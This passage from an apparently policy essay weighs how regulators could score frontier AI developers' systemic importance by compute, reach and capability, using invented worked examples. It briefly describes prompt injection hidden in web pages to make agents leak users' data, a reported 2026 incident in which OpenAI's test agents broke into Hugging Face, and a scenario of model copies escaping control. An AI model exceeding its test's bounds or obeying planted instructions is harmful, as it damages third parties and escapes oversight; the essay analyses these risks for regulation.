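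This differs from the harm that Basel's score represents, which is the harm to others when a firm fails. The closest equivalent would be a hospital or payment company suddenly losing access to a developer's models after building its systems on them. Röttger and colleagues expressly exclude such critical uses from their study, and a count of users does not measure them. A student who could switch to another chatbot in a minute and a hospital that would need months each count as one user, though the hospital may instead count as one API customer.

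Revenue might reflect dependence better, because firms presumably pay more for services that matter to them. It gives a very different picture of the two best-known developers. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), Axios attributed its figure to unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), Reuters relied on one source for Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July. Neither figure is audited. Six or seven weeks before the Axios report, The Business Times reported just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

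| Measure of reach | OpenAI's share of the two | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, with the September report for OpenAI | 52% | 48% |
| Revenue, with the August report for OpenAI | 38% | 62% |
| Weekly users, if OpenAI had ten times as many | 91% | 9% |

The ten-to-one ratio in the last row is invented, but its direction is plausible because ChatGPT is a mass-market product, while Anthropic sells much of its service to businesses. Measuring reach by revenue puts the two developers close together or Anthropic ahead, while measuring it by weekly users could give OpenAI nearly all of it. The two revenue rows differ by 14 percentage points. The world's dependence on OpenAI probably didn't change that much in a few weeks, so the reports may have used different definitions.

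Röttger and colleagues prefer user counts to revenue for deciding which companies should report, because even a small company can serve many people. This preference is right if the harm is biased information, which spreads through free and paid conversations alike. The case for revenue is stronger if the harm is losing a service, although revenue also rises when a developer merely raises its prices.

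### From models to developers

The AI Act classifies models, while a systemic-importance score would rank firms. A developer usually has several models, so a regulator must first decide how to summarise them.

| Model | Training operations | Capability index | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest, with restricted access | 10²⁷ | 165 | 5,000 |
| Main product | 2 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 300 million |
| Small, cheap version | 10²⁵ | 135 | 100 million |

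The developer's capability is 165 if the regulator uses the best model, but about 146 if it uses the average weighted by users. The first figure is more useful for assessing the risk of theft or misuse of the most powerful model, and the second for assessing what the public would lose if the developer shut down. Combining a capability of 165 with a reach of 400 million would be misleading, because no product has both.

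Adding up each model's users overstates a developer's reach when some people use more than one model. If 80 million people use both the main product and the small version, the developer has 320 million users, not 400 million. Röttger and colleagues suggest a count that avoids this by covering everyone who uses any of a company's models, without separating the models, although they intend it only for deciding which companies must report.

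Scoring developers instead of individual models also makes surveys more useful. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys for the AI Act because most people do not know which version of a model they are using. But people usually know whether they use ChatGPT, and the researchers accept that surveys might give reasonable estimates for whole products or model families.

The company that offers a model is often not the one that developed it. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude, and many companies host Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. People who use Claude through Amazon should count towards Anthropic's reach, so the regulator needs Amazon's data. Llama users count towards the harm Meta could do by influencing what people read, but hardly at all towards the harm its collapse would cause, because the copies on other companies' computers would keep working.

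Compute can be measured by a developer's largest training run or by the total across all its runs. The choice makes little difference in the invented example, where the total is only 21 percent above the largest run. It would matter more for a developer that trained 20 models of similar size. Neither figure includes the computing power the developer uses to serve customers.

### How the three dimensions overlap

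Compute and capability are related because developers use compute to produce capability. If compute enters the score only as a sign of capability, adding the two counts the same danger twice. The AI Act's list overlaps even more because it includes parameters, tokens and compute, and compute is roughly six times parameters multiplied by tokens. If a regulator scored all three in logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the score once under point (a), for parameters, and again under point (c), for compute.

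Suppose a score gives compute, capability and reach one third each, and developers' scores vary equally on all three. If compute and capability have a correlation of 0.8 and neither is correlated with reach, the effective weights are 39 percent for compute, 39 percent for capability and 22 percent for reach. Reach then counts for less than the third a regulator may have intended. The regulator could drop compute from the score once test results were available and keep it as an early warning for models still in training. If compute instead measured how many copies of a model a developer can run, it would describe a separate danger and could stay in the score.

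Reach is probably correlated with compute and capability too. Better models attract more users, whose payments fund more compute. Measuring reach by revenue would strengthen the correlation, because revenue funds compute directly and developers can charge more for capable models.

But the harms can be separate, and adding separate harms is not double counting. Röttger and colleagues argue that harm from biased information requires only a reasonably capable model with many users, whereas harm from help with a weapon might require only one user and a very capable model. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, also treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternative grounds for finding systemic risk. Somewhat inconsistently, the same sentence of the recital begins by stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

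Bank regulators can estimate such correlations from about a hundred banks, but there are far fewer frontier AI developers. With eight developers, a measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

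## Combining compute, reach and capability into one developer score

There are too few frontier AI developers to determine from data how much compute, reach and capability should each count, so a regulator would have to choose the weights and the formula by judgment. No regulator or scholar appears to have published a weighted score of AI developers' systemic importance. The closest proposals only name the dimensions that matter or set a threshold on one or two of them.

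### The nearest proposals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) suggest obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance, modelled on the Basel buckets. They cite an estimate that three companies held 88 percent of the market for businesses' API access to language models in late 2025, and worry that organisations relying on a few similar models will make the same mistakes at once. They offer no formula, and a score built from each developer's own figures would miss part of this danger, because two developers whose models share a flaw can do more damage together than their separate scores suggest.

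New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would create a council of American regulators that could designate "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". The council would consider a company's size, its interconnectedness and the lack of substitutes for its services, which are three of Basel's five categories. It would look in particular for services that hospitals, energy companies, banks or government agencies could not quickly replace. If a designated company failed, the government would take it over and turn it into a public utility.

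Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. One of their reasons is that models change too fast for a fixed definition. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering, could beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Yet training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2024 California bill.

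Another reason is that danger can come from a combination of models. A developer might own one model that is very good at acting on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. A score based only on the developer's best model would miss this. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, however, uses only spending, which is a poor guide to reach. The test also determines only which companies the law covers and does not rank them.

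Existing scores for AI companies measure things other than systemic importance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes several that grade conduct, for example against a draft of the EU's AI Act or the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Good conduct may make a disaster less likely, but systemic importance concerns how much damage one would cause.

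Other scores rate companies that use AI or compete with it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) combines its dimensions with a power-mean-type formula, because in a simple average an advanced AI application would hide a lack of usable data. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), which rates software firms, also does not let a good value automatically offset a critical one. Neither score measures the damage a developer could do to others.

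Developers' own proposals leave the same gap. OpenAI has proposed a regime, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on it from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that most of what the regime needs to function does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds.

### Three developers with the same score

Suppose a regulator has rescaled compute, reach and capability to run from 0 to 100. Developer A has a powerful model and few users. Developer B has a very popular product with modest capability. Developer C scores 40 on all three dimensions. In the three rows where one dimension has half the weight, the other two have a quarter each.

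| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 60 | 30 | 40 | |
| Reach | 10 | 80 | 40 | |
| Capability | 50 | 10 | 40 | |
| **Score with equal weights** | 40 | 40 | 40 | Tie |
| **Half on compute** | 45 | 37.5 | 40 | A, C, B |
| **Half on reach** | 32.5 | 50 | 40 | B, C, A |
| **Half on capability** | 42.5 | 32.5 | 40 | A, C, B |
| **Geometric mean** | 31.1 | 28.8 | 40 | C, A, B |
| **Maximum** | 60 | 80 | 40 | B, A, C |

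With equal weights, the regulator would impose the same obligations on all three developers, although they have little in common. Changing the weights changes which of A and B ranks higher but leaves C in the middle, because any weighted average of three 40s is 40. Changing the formula affects C's rank even though its score stays at 40. C ranks first under the geometric mean, which lowers A's and B's scores because their components are uneven, and last under the maximum, which counts only each developer's highest component.

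The choice also determines whether any developer qualifies. With a cut-off of 45, all three would be unregulated under either equal weights or the geometric mean. Putting half the weight on compute would bring in A, putting half on reach would bring in B, and taking the maximum would bring in both.

### Varying every choice at once

The table changes one choice at a time, which can mislead if the effect of one choice depends on another. The OECD's Handbook recommends varying all the choices together. Its uncertainty analysis recalculates the score under many combinations of choices and reports each country's range of ranks. Its sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice.

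Two normalisations, the four sets of weights in the table and three formulas (addition, the geometric mean and the maximum) give 24 ways to score the three developers. The first normalisation keeps the scores above. The second gives the leading developer on each dimension 100 points and scales the others in proportion, so A has 100 for compute, 12.5 for reach and 100 for capability. Tied developers each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

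The correlation ratio measures the share of the variation in a developer's rank that comes from one choice on its own. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli used it for categories, and it is applied here to the regulator's decisions. For the choice of formula, the ratio is the variance of the developer's three average ranks (under addition, the geometric mean and the maximum) divided by the variance of all 24 ranks.

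| Developer | Range of ranks | Times first outright | Due to normalisation | Due to weights | Due to formula | Due to combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 5 | 4% | 43% | 18% | 35% |
| B | 1 to 3 | 6 | 2% | 23% | 55% | 19% |
| C | 1 to 3 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each of the three developers can rank anywhere from first to last, so a published ranking would mostly reflect the regulator's choices. C is second under addition, first under the geometric mean and last under the maximum, whatever the weights and normalisation. A's rank, by contrast, depends most on the weights, averaging 2.6 when reach has half the weight and between 1.6 and 1.8 otherwise.

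The last column covers effects that appear only when choices combine. For example, the weights change A's rank a good deal under addition, less under the geometric mean and not at all under the maximum, which doesn't use them. The Handbook therefore calculates a total effect for each choice, which is its own share plus the shares of all combinations that include it. The total effect of the weights on A's rank is 75 percent, compared with 43 percent for the weights alone.

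The regulator should first settle any choice with a large share of its own, because doing so removes the most uncertainty. It can fix a choice with a total effect of zero at any value without affecting the result. If it cared only about C, it would not need to settle the weights.

Most real scores have too many possible combinations of choices to list, so the Handbook samples them at random. Its test on the Technology Achievement Index, for 23 countries, varied the normalisation, the weighting method, the formula and the choice among 20 experts' weights, and sometimes left out an indicator. The formula had the most influence, followed by the omission of indicators and the choice of expert. For most countries, more than half of the variation came from the way these choices interacted. The Netherlands did well when the geometric mean was combined with weights from a budget allocation, and badly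 when pairwise ranking was combined with weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

The countries at the top and bottom of the index moved little, while those in the middle moved a lot. AI developers would probably show the same pattern. A developer that leads on compute, reach and capability comes first, or joint first, under all 24 combinations, and a regulator has little need of a score to identify it. The ranking is least reliable for developers that are strong on some measures and weak on others, such as A and B, whose importance is also hardest to judge without a score.

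The percentages depend on which options the regulator includes, and the calculation treats every option as equally plausible. If the regulator has good reason to exclude the maximum, C never ranks below second. An analyst could also widen a range by adding an absurd formula. The analysis shows which choices need to be justified, and the justification has to come from an account of how a developer might cause harm.

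### Matching the rule to the harm

Multiplication fits harm that requires both capability and exposure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone hides instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing a user's private information. The total damage doubles if twice as many people use the agent, or if the agent can do twice as much damage with each user's accounts.

If the three measures are multiplied, however, a developer with no users scores zero, even though it can still cause harm that does not pass through users. In July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) gives the number of agents as nearly 700. The attack came from inside a test, so it could have happened just as easily if OpenAI had had no customers.

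That is good evidence that reach is not necessary for harm, but it comes from a single incident at one of the largest developers. Running hundreds of agents at once takes a lot of computing power, which a small laboratory may not have. The incident is therefore a better fit for a score that combines capability with the compute available to run models than for one based on capability alone.

The table applies a different rule to each of four kinds of harm. When a harm requires two factors, the score is their geometric mean. Compute stands for the number of model copies a developer can run.

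| Harm | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or misuses the best model | Capability | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Many copies of a model escape control | √(compute × capability) | 55 | 17 | 40 |
| Customers suddenly lose the service | Reach | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in a widely used agent | √(reach × capability) | 22 | 28 | 40 |

A ranks first for the first two harms, B for the third and C for the fourth. If any one of these harms would be serious enough to justify regulation, the regulator should look at each developer's highest score in the table, which is 55 for A, 80 for B and 40 for C. Taking the maximum over harms rather than over raw dimensions matters for a developer that has a lot of compute but has not yet produced a capable model with it.

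Legislators usually write such rules with "and" and "or". An "or" rule covers a developer if its highest value meets the threshold, and an "and" rule covers it if its lowest value does. A law that covered any developer with at least 50 points on compute, reach or capability would apply to A and B but not C. A law that covered only developers with at least 35 points on all three would apply to C alone.

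California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that the law's basic duties apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must do more, such as publish a company-wide safety framework. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of these extra duties, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and no product to sell.

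A company can spend far more than it earns. According to New Consensus, the start-up Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released a product. Such a company would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test as soon as it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year, but with little revenue it could stay outside SB 53's heavier duties however capable its models were. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but it has little to do with the harm in the first two rows of the table. A score of systemic importance should not treat a company's difficulty in affording compliance as evidence that it is harmless.

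According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a model has systemic risk under Article 51(1) of the AI Act if it meets any of the listed conditions. The paper objects that all of the most advanced models would then qualify, even one with near-perfect safeguards. It argues that a model should qualify only if it has high-impact capabilities and also actually poses a systemic risk, which would change part of the rule from an "or" to an "and".

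The Basel Committee would reject the objection if a bank raised it, because a safeguard mostly makes damage less likely and the score is calculated as if the failure has already happened. The objection is stronger for a safeguard that would limit the damage after a failure, such as a reliable way to shut down every running copy of a model.

Rules can also combine "and" with "or". Arizona bill HB 4098 covers a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, or if a developer trained it on the outputs of such a model. The last condition closes a loophole, because a developer can cheaply train a small model on a large model's answers.

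### Separate scores and reasoned overrides

The Basel score is a single number partly because the main requirement tied to it is also a single quantity, the amount of extra capital a bank must hold. Banks with higher scores must hold more, and capital absorbs losses whether they come from derivatives or from lending abroad. No single requirement covers the different risks from AI developers in this way. Developer A needs strong protection against theft of its model and secure conditions for testing it. Developer B needs a plan to keep its service running if the company fails, but a more thorough plan of that kind would not protect A's model from theft.

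Separate scores let a regulator tie each obligation to the harm it is meant to reduce. They also make disputes more precise, because a developer contesting how hard its service is to replace has to argue that point and cannot simply cite a low capability score. The drawbacks are more thresholds, more borderline cases and more results for the public to follow. With four scores, each subject to measurement error, a developer has four chances of being misclassified.

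A regulator could instead keep one score and depart from it when it gives a bad result, as Basel supervisors can if they document their reasons. The AI Act allows departures in both directions. The European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Overrides suit a new industry because nobody can write a formula for a kind of model that does not exist yet, but they also make lawsuits more likely. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and the council stopped contesting the ruling in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The council has designated no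 other firm since. AI developers could afford a similar lawsuit, and New Consensus's proposed council would designate them on similar grounds.

A published score could make an override easier to defend, provided that the regulator has said beforehand what the score leaves out. If the score excludes dependence by hospitals, for example, the regulator can justify an override by pointing out that forty hospitals depend on the company, and a court can examine that reason. Outsiders can also detect favouritism by checking how often the regulator departs from the score and in whose favour. If overrides become common, the formula no longer decides much and the regulator should change it.

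### Checking the score against events

Bank regulators have no record of the damage that failures cause, but they can compare their score with market measures. That comparison is difficult for AI developers, because a private company has no share price and a conglomerate's share price reflects the whole group. Alphabet's shares, for example, may fall because of its advertising business or its AI models, and a regression on the share price alone cannot separate the two.

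Better financial data may become available. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would require the Office of Financial Research to collect data from banks, insurers and funds on their exposure to the shares and debt of AI companies, including model developers. A regulator could use this data to estimate what a developer's bankruptcy would cost the financial system. The data would not help it judge the damage from a stolen model, and would help only indirectly in judging what customers would lose.

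A regulator could check reach more directly by studying service outages. When a developer's models stop working for a few hours, the regulator could record how many hospitals, banks and public offices had to stop work, and how many switched to a competitor. If the score is valid, outages at high-scoring developers should cause more disruption. But some customers that can wait out a short outage may be unable to cope with a permanent closure, so the test would understate how much they depend on the developer.

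Records of harmful incidents are limited as evidence because it is often unclear what caused an incident. Chin and colleagues describe a series of failures in Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company had made its own coding agent mandatory for most of its engineers. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. The cause was in dispute even though the same company had both developed and used the tools.

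When one company develops a model and another uses it, someone has to decide which of them an incident counts against. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran an advertising slogan that many people took as mocking South Korea's pro-democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, a generative AI tool allegedly wrote it. Reportedly, seven people took part in approving it, and some signed off without opening the attachments. A database could record this as a failure of the model, of Starbucks Korea's staff or of both.

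Incident counts also mix up likelihood and damage. A developer with many users will have many minor incidents, and a careless developer will have more than a careful one of the same importance. The most serious harms may be missing from the count. If eight developers went five years without a catastrophe, the record would still be statistically compatible with a risk of about 7 percent a year for each of them, and it would not show how bad a catastrophe would be.

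Near misses are more informative, because investigators can ask what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed. The Hugging Face incident can be used this way to judge whether a theory of harm is realistic, though one case is not enough to set a weight. However, developers discover many near misses only by looking for them, so the most careful developer may report the most.

A regulator will therefore have to rely heavily on expert judgement, but it can at least measure how consistent that judgement is. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* describes the lowest, middle and highest of its five grades before anyone assigns a grade, and provides for several independent assessments of the same company to see how far they agree. If trained assessors disagree about how replaceable a developer's service is, the regulator should not publish that score to the nearest point. Agreement would be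 encouraging but not conclusive, because assessors who read the same reports can make the same mistake.

### What firms gain by adjusting their numbers

A score that carries obligations gives developers a reason to change whatever it measures, and the formula determines which change lowers the score most. The table shows how far A's score would fall under equal weights if A cut one dimension by five points.

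| Formula | Compute, 60 to 55 | Reach, 10 to 5 | Capability, 50 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.9 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Under addition, A would lower its score by cutting whichever component is easiest to cut. Under the geometric mean, it would turn away its few outside users, which would bring its score to zero. It could then keep its most powerful model for internal use, where outsiders are least likely to notice a problem. Under the maximum, A could lower its score only by cutting compute, until compute falls to 50. B could raise its capability from 10 to 80 under the same rule without raising its score.

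An "or" rule is harder to evade than an "and" rule because a developer must stay below every threshold rather than just one, but it also covers more developers that may be harmless. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that some developers might stop training just short of a compute threshold and release models that are more error-prone and biased than they would have been with further training. A compute rule may also push developers towards designs that need fewer operations, which would lower their scores without making their models safer.

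Developers can adjust their compute figures somewhat by choosing what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a regulator should count a training run that crashed and restarted, an experiment that failed, or the operations of a model that keeps learning after release. American states could answer differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's does not. Reporting false figures is harder. Erben and colleagues point out that companies that rent out computing power could help verify a developer's figures without seeing its secrets. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips for undeclared training runs.

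Capability raises a worse problem, because much of the evidence comes from the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to investigate or disclose them. A score that rises with test results would give them the same reason. A regulator could reduce the problem by running the tests itself, or by giving untested models a high default score that developers could lower only by allowing a thorough test. The default score would be hard on small developers that cannot afford testing, unless the regulator paid for it.

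A developer could also lower its score by dividing its research spending among several legal entities, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already deals with this elsewhere, for example by treating banks under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This is convincing for simple splits, but it is less clear how to treat a close partnership between two independent companies when one supplies the computing power and the other the models.

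### One number or several

The dispute over composite scores long predates frontier AI. The OECD's Handbook quotes a description of two camps. The "aggregators" think a summary number can capture something real and is very useful for getting the attention of the media and policymakers. The "non-aggregators" would publish only a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

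The case for combining AI developers' compute, reach and capability into one score is mainly administrative. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have little technical expertise to spare, and a regulator with a dozen inspectors has to decide where to send them first. A formula also makes the regulator's priorities public, whereas a council that weighs size, interconnectedness and substitutes in private can reach any result it likes. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers need clear criteria, and that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

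Developers can only partly predict their own composite score. They can count their own computing operations, but their reach score may depend on competitors' figures and their capability score on a benchmark index that someone else updates. Banks already have this problem with their market shares. For a developer, it would affect more parts of the score, in an industry that changes much faster, and the developer might learn only after a product launch that it had crossed the threshold. Simple thresholds on compute and spending are cruder, but a company can plan around them.

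Simple rules may also be easier to pass, because a score with contested weights would give opponents more to attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares American state bills with rules abroad and finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

The main argument against a single score is that it hides the information a regulator needs to act. A, B and C all score 40, and a regulator can't tell from that figure which of them needs better security and which needs a continuity plan. According to the Handbook, composite indicators can disguise serious failings in one dimension and make the right remedy harder to identify. Publishing the three components beside the total would help, as the Basel Committee does with its indicators, but the legal obligations would still depend on the total.

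A single score is easier to defend when the obligation is a single amount, such as a fee. New Consensus wants the technology sector to pay into a fund for dealing with failed AI companies, partly through taxes on compute. A regulator could instead divide the cost according to systemic importance, but each developer's share would still depend heavily on the formula. If A, B and C had to raise $3 billion in total in proportion to their scores, each would pay $1 billion under an equally weighted sum. C would pay $1.2 billion under the geometric mean and $670 million under the maximum.
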